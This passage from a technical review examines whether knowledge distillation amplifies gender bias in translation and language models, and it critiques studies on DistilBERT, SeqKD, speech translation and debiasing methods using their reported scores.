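*Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is the study that most directly attributes the problem to capacity and the distillation loss. It examines DistilBERT, a small student of Google's language model BERT. Both are masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words rather than to translate. DistilBERT trains on ordinary text, not on sentences that BERT wrote, and learns to match the probabilities that BERT gives to each possible word. Its training is therefore closer to word-level distillation than to SeqKD.

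#### The Sentence Embedding Association Test

The researchers measured bias with the Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT). A language model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences that the model treats as similar have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures this similarity on a scale from −1 to 1.

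SEAT uses plain sentences such as "This is a [word]". For each sentence w with a gendered word, it compares the similarity to two sets of sentences, A (for example, words about careers) and B (words about family):

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The final score compares the male sentences X with the female sentences Y:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y

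A score of zero means no difference between the genders. If s averages 0.02 for the male sentences and −0.02 for the female ones, with a standard deviation of 0.04, then d = 0.04 / 0.04 = 1. Multiplying every value of s by ten would give the same score, so SEAT measures how consistently the model separates the two genders, not how strong the association is.

#### The number of layers

Ahn and colleagues trained versions of DistilBERT with different numbers of layers. Students with fewer layers tended to have higher average SEAT scores, with a correlation of −0.82. In a linear fit, the number of layers accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the score.

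However, every model in this experiment was distilled. Without models of the same sizes trained on text alone, the correlation can't show whether small students are more biased than other small models. It also can't show whether the students are more biased than their teacher, because the paper never gives a SEAT score for BERT itself. The row labelled "Original Teacher" has the same six scores as the standard DistilBERT, so it describes a student of the unmodified teacher. Ahn and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that DistilBERT is more biased than BERT.

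#### The loss

DistilBERT's training loss is the sum of three terms, which train the student to predict hidden words, produce embeddings that point in the same direction as BERT's, and match BERT's output probabilities. The average SEAT score was 0.992 with all three terms, 0.960 without the embedding term, and 0.670 without the output-matching term. The researchers concluded that transferring the teacher's knowledge improves the student's understanding of language but also increases its gender bias. On GLUE, a set of general language tasks, the student scored 76.7 with all three terms and 75.2 without the output-matching term.

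The six scores behind the average of 0.670 actually average 0.697, so one of the published figures is probably a misprint. More importantly, the improvement depends on how the test sentences express gender:

| Association | Gender shown by | All three terms | Without output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | Names | 1.236 | 1.093 |
| Mathematics and arts | Names | 1.428 | 0.139 |
| Science and arts | Names | 1.347 | 0.653 |
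| Career and family | Pronouns | 0.499 | 0.292 |
| Mathematics and arts | Pronouns | 0.907 | 1.153 |
| Science and arts | Pronouns | 0.534 | 0.852 |

The average falls by more than half for names, from 1.34 to 0.63, but rises for pronouns, from 0.65 to 0.77. If the researchers had tested only pronouns, they would have concluded that matching the teacher's probabilities reduces bias. Pronouns are also the cue that matters most in translation tests such as WinoMT.

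*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* nevertheless cites this study as evidence that SeqKD typically amplifies the teacher's biases because frequent tokens become over-represented. Ahn and colleagues tested neither SeqKD nor token frequency, and the loss term they blame isn't part of SeqKD.

### Students as large as their teachers

If a lack of capacity caused the extra bias, students as large as their teachers should have none. Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*. They trained three 12-layer BERT teachers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and distilled them into students with between 1 and 12 layers. They then measured several kinds of bias, including gender bias, with SEAT, a similar test for single words,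 and a test based on the task itself. In that last test, "The woman bought a car" neither follows from nor contradicts "The physician bought a car", so any answer other than "neutral" relies on an assumption about the physician's gender.

Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. Bias was highest at 4 layers in most tests. Students smaller than that were mostly less biased, but their accuracy fell more steeply. Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may make students more biased than their teachers. But this doesn't explain the bias of the 12-layer students, which had as many layers as the teachers and about the same accuracy. It also doesn't explain why the smallest students were less biased.

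The 12-layer students also started from random parameters, while their teachers had already learned from a large amount of general text. Bias scores varied a lot, even among the three teachers. The study is therefore evidence against a simple rule that smaller models are more biased, but it is weaker evidence for any other cause.

Vamvas and Sennrich's Russian results raise the same problem for translation, because students as large as their teachers had less than half the teachers' female accuracy. Capacity may explain why female accuracy fell as the students got smaller, but it can't explain a difference between models of the same size.

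### Smaller students that looked less biased

*Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?* (Xu and Hu, 2022) starts from two opposing predictions. A smaller model might rely more on common patterns and become more biased, or it might retain less of the biased content that a large model memorises. Xu and Hu distilled GPT-2, a text-generating model, into students with 4 to 10 layers. They measured gender bias by counting how often a model preferred a sentence that contradicts the stereotype to one that follows it, using 1,584 WinoBias examples. Smaller students preferred the contradicting sentence more often. On StereoSet, which also covers race, nationality and profession, they found no clear trend.

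Xu and Hu's choice of measure may have produced their result. A model that had learned nothing about occupations would pick each sentence about half the time and appear unbiased. The smaller students were also worse at predicting text in general, and Xu and Hu acknowledge that this could account for the students' lower bias. They tried to rule out size as the cause by testing three sizes of DialoGPT, an undistilled conversational model, and found no similar trend. But DialoGPT differs from GPT-2's students in more than distillation, so it is a poor substitute for a same-size baseline. Xu and Hu also say that their test sets were small enough that chance could explain the pattern.

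Hessenthaler and colleagues criticise the study for using some models that others had already distilled and for ignoring random variation between training runs. They also criticise Ahn and colleagues for relying on a single measure of bias. Results on other tasks are also mixed. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) tested models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Distillation reduced gender bias when the models were used in the language of their training data, but often increased it when they were trained in one language and used in another.

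### How the measure can reverse the result

A model can have a weak stereotype and still make many gender errors. Suppose that a large and a small translation model give "Ärztin" these probabilities:

| Model | No cue | With "her" | Output with "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | 73% | die Ärztin |
| Small | 12% | 27% | der Arzt |

Without a gender cue, the large model favours the masculine more than the small one does, so it would score as more biased on a test of its associations. When the sentence contains "her", only the large model gets the gender right. Shrinking this model would reduce its stereotyping but also lower its accuracy on female referents.

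Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, found a reversal of this kind in real language models, though they did not distill any of them. They first gave the models a blank followed by "worked as a" and an occupation, and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. Larger models followed occupational stereotypes more strongly. They then tested the models on Winogender and counted gender errors, which are cases where changing the pronoun's gender changed the model's answer. Larger models made fewer errors on this test.

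Even on Winogender, the result depends on the measure. In the DeBERTa family, the largest model made fewer errors of every kind than the smallest, but gender errors made up 41% of its errors, compared with 20% for the smallest. All of the largest model's gender errors followed the stereotype.

SEAT and Xu and Hu's test mainly measure associations, while WinoMT and SimpleGEN measure whether a model follows a cue. The capacity explanation is about following cues, so the translation tests bear on it more directly. A small student could have a low association score even if the explanation is correct, and a high SEAT score supports the explanation only indirectly. In *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*, Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues (2024) left out embedding tests partly because bias in embeddings need not appear in the text a model writes. They found that the same compression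 method could increase one kind of bias in one language model and barely affect it in another.

A score can also improve because a model stops answering. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, tested small distilled language models on questions that offered "unknown" as an answer. Some questions gave enough information to identify a person who contradicted the stereotype. The original model picked a person in 99% of these cases, and one distilled version did so in 60%. By the usual measure, stereotyped answers fell by 20 percentage points, but they fell by less than 5 points among the questions where the model picked a person. WinoMT can instead make a model's score worse, because it counts a missing occupation as a gender error.

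## Third explanation: the student copies what the teacher gets wrong

The SeqKD training loss treats every teacher translation as correct. If the teacher translates "doctor" as the masculine "der Arzt" when the doctor is a woman, the student lowers its loss by doing the same. A larger student would learn the error too, and changing the teacher's search method would hardly help if the teacher assigns the feminine form almost no probability.

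The teacher's translations may also lack information that the human translations contained. A human translator who has read the whole article may know that the doctor is a woman and write "die Ärztin", even though the sentence doesn't indicate her gender. A teacher given only the sentence will usually write "der Arzt", and a student trained on its output can't recover the lost information.

### Inheriting and amplifying

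A student inherits an error if it learned the error from the teacher and makes it about as often. It amplifies the error if it makes it more often than a stated baseline does. Suppose the teacher gets the gender wrong for 40% of women. A perfect copy would also be wrong for 40%, so if the student is wrong for 50%, copying can't account for the other 10 points. But if the baseline is a same-size model trained on human translations, and that model is wrong for 30%, even a perfect copy of the teacher amplifies the bias.

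Copying the teacher can also make a student more accurate for women. Vamvas and Sennrich's 51-million-parameter German students, distilled from the published teachers, were far more accurate for women than baselines of the same size, probably because their teachers handled gender much better. But copying can't explain why their largest Russian students did worse for women than teachers of the same size.

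### A teacher that can't hear the speaker

The clearest test of inheritance comes from speech translation, where the student receives information that the teacher lacks. When an English speaker says "I was born in Mumbai", the Italian translation needs "sono nata" for a woman and "sono nato" for a man. The English words don't show which is right, but the speaker's voice often gives a clue. Developers have little translated speech to train on, so the teacher is often a text translation model, which receives only a transcript of the recording given to the student.

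Let x be the words, v the voice and t a translation. The teacher's probability q(t | x) doesn't depend on v, so the student's loss is lowest when

p(t | x, v) = q(t | x)

for every voice. The best student by this measure ignores the voice completely.

Human translations do teach a model to use cues to the speaker's gender. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied speech models trained only on MuST-C, a corpus of TED talks with human translations. The more accurate model chose the right gender for 77–81% of the feminine words that referred to the speaker. In Spanish, 173 of the 197 feminine words it wrote were more common in the masculine in its training data, so it wasn't just repeating the more common form. When the researchers masked parts of the recordings, the English word that most often determined the gender was "I".

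A masculine skew can also grow without distillation, as it did in the same model. When the model didn't have the recording, it gave masculine forms 74–81% of the probability on average, although their share in the training data was only 68–71%.

### The MuST-SHE test set

*Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard test for this problem, built from MuST-C. The test has 1,062 segments for Italian and 1,074 for French, with roughly equal numbers of feminine and masculine cases. In Category 1, speakers refer to themselves and only their voice suggests their gender. In Category 2, words such as "she" or "mom" suggest the gender. The distillation studies used Category 1, which has 560 segments for Italian and 612 for French.

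For each human translation, linguists wrote a copy with the gendered words switched. "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" ("I was born and brought up in Mumbai") became "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". A program can then check whether a model produced the correct form of each word, the wrong form or neither. Gender accuracy is

correct / (correct + wrong)

so a missing word doesn't count as a gender error, as it would on WinoMT. One distilled Italian model produced the correct form for 12.3% of the words in women's segments and the wrong form for 46.5%. Its gender accuracy for women was 12.3 / (12.3 + 46.5) = 20.9%.

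The calculation excludes the other 41.2% of the words. In a manual check of similar models, about a third of such cases were mistranslations, and the rest were acceptable wordings that used a synonym or avoided showing gender.

### Scores with and without distillation

*On Knowledge Distillation for Direct Speech Translation* tested a distilled model for Italian. Gaido, Negri and Turchi (2022), in *Direct Speech-to-Text Translation Models as Students of Text-to-Text Models*, added French and another comparison model. They trained the student in three stages:

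1. The teacher translated the transcripts of large speech collections, and the student learned from these translations with SeqKD and word-level distillation combined.
2. The student continued with word-level distillation on speech that had human translations.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the student, which means that they trained it further, on those human translations without the teacher.

The table shows gender accuracy:

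| Model | Italian, women | Italian, men | French, women | French, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, reading the transcript | 16.3% | 88.5% | 16.2% | 89.6% |
| Student after stage 2 | 20.9% | 84.9% | 26.9% | 79.4% |
| Student after stage 3 | 33.6% | 80.5% | 32.3% | 79.6% |
| Speech model without distillation | 33.2% | 88.5% | 37.2% | 75.4% |

After stage 2, the student had inherited most of the teacher's masculine default but was still somewhat more accurate for women than the teacher, so it didn't amplify the teacher's bias. Distillation did amplify bias relative to the undistilled speech model, whose accuracy for women was 12.3 points higher than the student's in Italian and 10.3 points higher in French. However, the student had a better BLEU score in French, 32.0 compared with 25.9 for the undistilled model.

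The undistilled model comes from a separate study and may differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of the harm. Stage 2 may also have weakened the teacher's influence. In word-level distillation, the teacher predicts each word given the human translation up to that point. After "Sono nata e", even a teacher without access to the speaker's voice should favour the feminine "cresciuta". The student would not get this help from SeqKD alone.

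Fine-tuning on human translations closed the gap for women in Italian but left one of about five points in French. In Italian, accuracy for men fell to 80.5%, eight points below the undistilled model. The earlier study reached a more pessimistic conclusion because it compared the fine-tuned student with a model that scored 49.5% for women in Italian. That model generated translations letter by letter, which improves gender accuracy, so distillation did not cause all of the difference. It was also trained partly on machine-translated text and may have inherited some bias from it.

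The students picked up other faults too. The teacher was trained mostly on single sentences and tended to stop after the first full stop. When a recording contained several sentences, the students often translated only the first. Gaido and colleagues inspected outputs from the fine-tuned students and found no such omissions.

The student also preferred common verb tenses. It translated "That meant I was going to be on television" with "stavo andando" ("I was going"), where the fine-tuned model correctly used "sarei andata". The student's version has the wrong tense and no longer shows that the speaker is a woman.

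### Training entirely on machine translations

*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (Bansal, Joshi et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft model trained on about 75,000 hours of English speech. Microsoft's text translation service supplied all the Spanish and Italian translations, so the training was effectively SeqKD. The model's gender accuracy for women was 10.1% in Spanish and 8.8% in Italian, compared with 98.6% and 96.6% for men. These scores are consistent with the student inheriting its teacher's bias, but without the translation service's own scores, we can't tell whether the student was more biased than its teacher.

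The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite the translations of 2 million recordings to match the speaker's gender. After fine-tuning on these, accuracy for women rose to 87.1% in Spanish and 84.7% in Italian, while accuracy for men fell by less than two points. The model evidently had enough capacity to use the speaker's voice once the translations it was trained on matched the speaker's gender. During fine-tuning, the researchers also trained it to recognise the speaker's gender, which may account for some of the gain.

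Speech models can lose this information, and score low for women, because of their design as well as their machine-translated training text. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on MuST-C with newer systems that connect a speech component to a text translator. One of the newer systems, Meta's SeamlessM4T, had an average accuracy for women of 14.3%, compared with 78.5% for the older model. A classifier could identify the speaker's gender from the older model's internal representation of the recording, but did little better than guessing with the representation that reached SeamlessM4T's text translator.

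### Inferring gender from a voice

Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues warn in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) that the voice can be a misleading guide to gender for transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. MuST-SHE contains almost no such speakers, so a model could score well on it and still regularly misgender them.

The researchers labeled each speaker's gender in the training data using the pronouns in the speaker's TED profile instead of guessing it from the recording. They note that pronouns show how people accept being referred to, which may differ from their gender identity. They left out the few speakers who use "they", partly because the human translations didn't use gender-neutral wording for them.

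Conti and colleagues do not recommend that models infer gender from voices, and Fucci and colleagues have similar reservations. Ignoring the voice may be reasonable for a translation system, but in these experiments the teacher defaulted to masculine forms instead of neutral ones, and the student learned to do the same.

A system can let speakers choose which gendered forms it uses for them. The 2020 study built separate models for feminine and masculine forms and tested them on voices of the other gender. In Italian, the masculine model used masculine forms for 94.2% of the words when the speaker was a woman, but the feminine model used feminine forms for only 64.6% when the speaker was a man. Bansal and colleagues offer masculine, feminine and automatic settings in one model. Across all speakers, the feminine setting produced feminine forms in 89.1% of cases for Spanish and 87.5% for Italian.

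### Memorised text and hallucinations

Student models for speech translation inherited a very common error. Dankers and Raunak examined whether students for text translation also pick up rare ones. In five language directions, they compared students with their larger teachers and with same-size baselines trained on the original translations. The students were trained on an original translation only when the teacher's output matched it word for word, which happened in 18.4% of cases on average.

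The researchers measured exact matches with the originals and three kinds of fault. The first is extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the complete original translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source. For example, a model might receive the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team", without the words for "football", and write "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". The other two are hallucinations, outputs with little connection to the source. In one kind, the model gives many different sources the same translation, and in the other, it repeats a phrase over and over.

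These are the averages over the five directions:

| Measure | Teacher | Student | Same-size baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches with the original translations | 18.4% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Extractive memorisation, as a share of exact matches | 2.10% | 1.25% | 0.83% |
| Same translation for many sources | 1.01% | 0.99% | 0.89% |
| Repeated phrases | 0.017% | 0.041% | 0.033% |

Compared with the baselines, the students had slightly more exact matches, 57% more extractive memorisation and 13.8% more hallucinations of the first kind. The percentages are averages of the increases in each direction, so they differ slightly from those calculated from the table. On all three measures, the students scored between the baselines and the teachers. They therefore inherited part of the teachers' behaviour, and amplified it only relative to the baselines.

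Copying can't be the whole cause of repeated phrases, however, because the students produced them more than twice as often as their teachers. The baselines also produced them nearly twice as often as the teachers, which suggests that most of the increase comes from the models' smaller size.

The teachers in the main experiment used greedy decoding, whereas SeqKD normally uses beam search. When the researchers tried beam search in two of the translation directions, the students repeated phrases less often than the baselines. Extractive memorisation also fell, and in one direction it was slightly below the baseline's level. The 57% figure may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary SeqKD.

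The form of distillation also affects what the student inherits. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that word-level distillation reduced memorisation. The student reproduced 0.07% of its training passages, compared with 0.17% for a same-size baseline. Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, the student memorised only 18. A student trained on the teacher's finished text memorised about as much overall but inherited 2.7 times as many passages that only the teacher had memorised.

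### Which errors a student is likely to copy

Dankers and Raunak's students reproduced the teacher's exact translation for 35.3% of the training sentences, but very rarely when the teacher's confidence in it was low. Where the original sentence pairs were poor, for example because the translation belonged to another sentence, the students scored higher than their teachers on an automatic quality metric. A student seems to drop many of its teacher's irregular, low-confidence mistakes and keep the confident ones.

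Dankers and Raunak did not measure gender, but a masculine default is often a confident and regular error. In the mechanic example, all 128 Spanish translations the model produced for "they" were masculine. A student trained on such output would probably learn the pattern.

The same filtering could remove correct translations. If a teacher occasionally writes "die Ärztin" correctly but with low confidence, the student may drop it along with the random mistakes. The student would then make more errors about women than its teacher. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a researcher would only need to compare students' gender errors on sentences where the teacher was confident with those where it was unsure.

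## What happens when the decoding, the loss or the data is changed

Researchers can test each explanation of the bias by removing the proposed cause and training a new student. If the teacher's search discards feminine forms, a synthetic corpus with more varied translations should make the student less biased. If the bias comes from the student's size and loss, changing the loss should reduce it even if the size stays the same. If the student copies the teacher's errors, correcting the teacher or the text it generates should reduce those errors in the student. Researchers have tried all three kinds of change, mostly to reduce bias rather than to find its cause, and several experiments used language models or classifiers instead of translation models.

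### Ten translations per sentence

SeqKD normally trains the student on one beam search translation of each sentence. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues had the teacher write up to ten. If the translations of a source sentence s are t₁ to t_M, the student's loss on that sentence is

L = − Σₘ log p(tₘ | s)

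where m runs from 1 to M. With M = 1 and beam search, this is ordinary SeqKD. If the teacher samples instead, each translation turns up about as often as the teacher's probability for it implies. As M grows, L/M therefore approaches the full distillation loss that Kim and Rush could not compute. Rarer forms such as "Ärztin" should then survive in the synthetic corpus.

The researchers compared five ways of producing the translations:

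- Beam search returns the ten highest-scoring candidates.
- Diverse beam search splits the beam into ten groups and penalises each group for repeating the choices of the others.
- Top-k sampling draws each token at random from the ten likeliest.
- Top-p sampling draws each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than 0.7.
- Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples 256 candidates and keeps those that most resemble the rest.

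They left out plain sampling because the samples would have been poor. Their teacher was trained with label smoothing, a technique that gives unlikely tokens extra probability.

The cut-offs in the two sampling methods affect which gendered tokens can be sampled. Suppose the teacher gives the masculine token a probability of 75% and the feminine token 25%. Top-p sampling then keeps only the masculine token, as greedy decoding would, while top-k sampling keeps both. If the teacher's search causes the bias, top-k text should produce less biased students than top-p text wherever the teacher gives one gender a much higher probability.

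With 100,000 source sentences and one translation of each, students generally translated better after learning from beam search or MBR text than from sampled text. With ten translations of each, students usually did better with sampled text. Variety seems to be the reason, because when the researchers kept only the best of the ten samples for each English sentence, the Swahili student did no better than with one random sample. With a million source sentences, sampling no longer had a consistent advantage.

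For gender, they used WinoMT and contrastive conditioning, in which a second model judges whether a translation fits a man or a woman better. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Swahili | Igbo | Bambara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (NLLB-200) | 52.9 | 52.7 | 58.3 |
| Student, one beam search translation | 49.2 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Student, ten from beam search | 51.0 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| Student, ten from diverse beam search | 50.4 | 50.4 | 51.5 |
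| Student, ten from top-p sampling | 51.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Student, ten from top-k sampling | 51.7 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
| Student, ten from MBR | 50.1 | 49.4 | 52.5 |

The table only partly supports the conclusion by Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues that every method reduced gender bias and that sampling reduced it most. Ten beam search translations lowered the Bambara score, and MBR did not change the Igbo score. Increasing the number of beam search translations to ten accounts for 1.8 of the 2.5 points gained in Swahili and 0.8 of the 1.1 gained in Igbo, and sampling adds the rest. Top-k text did no better than top-p text in any language.

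The differences are small enough for chance to matter. On a test of about 3,700 sentences, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The Swahili gain is roughly twice that second standard error, and the Igbo gain is smaller than it. The researchers don't report how much the gender scores varied between training runs.

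### Languages with little gender to get wrong

These scores are weak evidence about gender bias, because Swahili, Igbo and Bambara have no masculine and feminine nouns or pronouns. The Swahili word *daktari*, for example, can mean a doctor of either gender.

Speakers of such languages can still express gender with separate words when required, according to the linguist Greville Corbett, quoted in Grammaticon's *Sex-based and non-sex-based gender systems*. A Swahili translation could include the equivalent of "woman doctor", but it would also be correct with only the word for "doctor".

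The teacher's scores also look odd as a measure of gender accuracy, because the highest was for Bambara, the language it translates worst. Its chrF++ score, which measures translation quality mainly by matching characters, was 30.9 for Bambara, 41.0 for Igbo and 59.2 for Swahili.

The teacher was also used as the judge, which could explain part of the students' improvement. A student that learns from ten samples may imitate the teacher's wording more closely, and so get scores closer to the teacher's for reasons unrelated to gender. NLLB-200 is also biased itself. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested it alongside GPT-4, mBART-50 and Google Translate on translation between English and genderless languages such as Persian and Finnish. All the models preferred masculine pronouns when stereotypes were involved.

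For these reasons, the rise from 49.2% to 51.7% in Swahili neither supports nor refutes the idea that beam search causes the bias.

### Correct translations lower in the list

Saunders and colleagues worked with languages that do mark gender. Choosing the candidate with the correct gender from a list of 20 had already raised their German accuracy from 59.0% to 74.3%. They then added a second search to put more gendered variants on the list:

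1. The model translates the sentence with ordinary beam search and writes, for example, "el médico".
2. A program lists the masculine and feminine forms of each gendered word, here "el" or "la" and "médico" or "médica".
3. The model searches again, but only among translations built from these forms.
4. The researchers again choose the candidate with the correct gender.

This raised accuracy to 84.2% for German, 66.3% for Spanish and 65.3% for Hebrew. These figures rely on WinoMT's labels to identify the person the pronoun refers to. When a language model identified the person instead, accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.8%, 63.5% and 62.8%, and German BLEU was about the same as without the method.

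The variants helped very little without step 4. When the researchers took the most likely candidate from the second search, German accuracy stayed at 59.0%, because the model still gave the wrong forms a higher probability. Further training on gendered occupation sentences didn't fully solve this either. Spanish accuracy was 62.1% after that training, and reranking a list of 20 candidates raised it to 73.9%.

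These results support the first part of the search explanation, that the model can produce correct forms but beam search discards them. They don't test the second part, because the researchers trained no students. A SeqKD teacher could generate its synthetic corpus with the same method and, if the explanation is right, the student would then translate references to women more accurately. The corpus would still contain mostly masculine forms where the English gives no cue to gender.

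Sequence interpolation, an existing variant of SeqKD, might have a similar effect. It picks the teacher's candidate with the highest BLEU against the human translation, which slightly favours "die Ärztin" if the human translator wrote it. *On Knowledge Distillation for Direct Speech Translation* compared it with ordinary SeqKD and found almost the same overall quality (BLEU scores of 13.3 and 13.4), but the comparison didn't include gender.

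### Blending "he" and "she" in the loss

Ahn and colleagues kept the size of DistilBERT, a small language model, and changed its loss with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training examples. They took ten word pairs from earlier research, including "he" and "she", "father" and "mother", and "John" and "Mary". Whenever one of these words occurred in the text, they used the blends

x̄ = λ x_male + (1 − λ) x_female

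ȳ = λ y_male + (1 − λ) y_female

Here x is the list of numbers representing the word in the student's input, y is the teacher's output before it is converted into probabilities, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.3, the student receives an input that is 30% "he" and 70% "she", and learns to match a teacher output blended in the same proportions.

The average score on SEAT, a test of gender associations in which zero means none, fell from 0.992 to 0.738. The average on the GLUE language tasks stayed at 76.7, although five of the eight tasks got slightly worse and a gain of 2.2 points on another made up for them. Ahn and colleagues also distilled a student from a teacher that had undergone debiasing, meaning training to reduce its bias. Averaging their six SEAT scores by how the test sentences express gender gives a less favourable picture of mixup:

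| Student | Names | Pronouns | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 1.34 | 0.65 | 0.992 |
| Debiased teacher | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.836 |
| Mixup | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.738 |

Mixup reduced the score for pronouns by more than half but the score for names by only a tenth. The pairs included several pronouns but only two names, so mixup mainly affected the words it had blended. The student of the debiased teacher did better than mixup on names.

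The result also depended on what Ahn and colleagues blended. Blending the inputs alone gave an average of 0.830. Blending both the teacher's output scores and its output embeddings gave 1.034, slightly worse than no mixup, and they don't know why.

The experiment shows that changing the loss can lower the score even when the student's size stays the same. It is weaker evidence of what raised the score, because making "he" and "she" nearly interchangeable should weaken their associations with careers or family regardless of what caused them.

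The same method could harm translation. A translator needs the difference between "he" and "she" to choose between "Arzt" and "Ärztin", and a student that learned to treat the two pronouns alike would lose its main cue. SeqKD also gives the student only finished text, so there are no teacher scores to blend.

### Swapping genders in the training text

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) changed both the teacher's probabilities and the training text. They distilled a 12-layer GPT-2 into a 6-layer student, which learned from ordinary text and from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, as in word-level distillation.

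A program swapped the gendered words in the training text, for example "she" for "he" and "mother" for "father". The researchers checked 500 swapped texts by hand and found errors in 22. They then used the swapped text in two ways, separately and together. One was to add it to the training data. The other was to combine the teacher's probabilities for the original and the swapped version. Suppose that the teacher gives these probabilities:

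| Next word | After "She works as a" | After "He works as a" | Average | Maximum, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| builder | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With either the average or the maximum, the student has the same target after "she" as after "he".

To measure bias, the researchers had each model continue 10,195 sentence beginnings about professions, such as the start of a definition of an animator. A program classified the continuations as male, female or neutral. With m male and f female texts in a group of professions, the equitability score is the smaller of m/f and f/m, so equal numbers give 1. The table shows the average over 18 groups, along with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

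| Model | Equitability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 | 25.2 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 0.492 | 40.9 |
| Student, combined probabilities (maximum) | 0.565 | 41.1 |
| Student, swapped text added | 0.748 | 40.9 |
| Student, both changes | 0.901 | 41.7 |
| Published distilled model, fine-tuned on original and swapped text | 0.869 | 41.6 |

The ordinary student was more biased than its teacher. Correcting the teacher's probabilities brought the student's bias back to about the teacher's level, and adding the swapped text reduced the bias much more. Copying from the teacher therefore explains only part of the imbalance in this kind of distillation, because the student also learns from human text that is also imbalanced. In SeqKD the teacher generates all the target text, so correcting that text might have a larger effect.

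The improvement didn't carry over to other measures. After both changes, the student's embeddings had a stronger association between gender and career or family than the ordinary student's, with an effect size of 0.532 compared with 0.314. Gupta and colleagues also used the models to predict people's occupations from their biographies. The average gap between men and women in how often the predictions were right barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.102. Deleting gendered words from the biographies reduced it to 0.066 in a similar student.

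Equitability also doesn't measure whether a model follows gender cues. A model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would score close to 1. The equivalent in translation is the balance of masculine and feminine forms in sentences without a cue. A student could improve that balance and still use "der Arzt" for a doctor the source sentence identifies as a woman.

Swapping genders is harder in languages with grammatical gender. To turn "der erfahrene Arzt" ("the experienced doctor") into a phrase about a woman, a program has to change the article and the noun, and in many other phrases the adjective too.

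### Students of debiased teachers

Developers could also correct the teacher before distillation, but the student may not keep the correction. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tests this with eight debiasing methods, using models that classify images or perform language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It covers reliance on shortcuts in general, not gender bias in particular, and tests each model on ordinary examples and on harder ones where the shortcuts fail.

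For each method, they trained a large model, a small model without a teacher, and a small model with the large one as its teacher. The small model without a teacher is a same-size baseline, which many studies of distillation lack. On average, the students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary examples and 7.3 points below on hard ones. They did slightly better than the small models without a teacher on ordinary examples and about the same on hard ones. In Vamvas and Sennrich's German regression, the students' accuracy for women similarly lagged behind their BLEU.

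The size of the effect is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues define bias as the gap between the scores on ordinary and hard examples. The students scored 5.1 points lower than their teachers on ordinary examples and 7.3 points lower on hard ones, so the gap should be 2.2 points wider, but the paper reports 12.7.

They also tried three remedies:

| Method | Loss on ordinary examples | Loss on hard examples |
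|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Better training data | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Distilling in steps through intermediate sizes | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Starting the student from the teacher's parameters | 4.7 | 6.5 |

Better data helped most. The gain from distilling in steps suggests that a teacher's debiasing is harder to pass on when the student is much smaller. Larger teachers did not reliably produce less biased students. The smallest German students in Vamvas and Sennrich's experiment may be a similar case, since those with the stronger teachers almost always got the gender wrong when the person was a woman.

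All of these students learned from the teacher's output scores. A SeqKD student would learn only from the debiased teacher's text, which might pass on the correction better or worse than the scores do.

### Fine-tuning a distilled translator

The nearest thing to gender-balanced fine-tuning of a distilled translator comes from speech. Gaido and colleagues started from a student that had inherited a masculine default from a text-only teacher and had then trained on human translations. They fine-tuned it on TED talks labelled with the speaker's gender, of which 1,569 were by men and 725 by women. In one version, a single model received the label along with the recording. In another, they trained separate models on the women's and the men's talks. The table shows how often each got the gender of words about the speaker right:

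| Model | Italian, women | Italian, men | French, women | French, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 33.6% | 80.5% | 32.3% | 79.6% |
| One model with labels, equal data | 68.8% | 60.6% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| One model with labels, all data | 69.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% | 75.0% |
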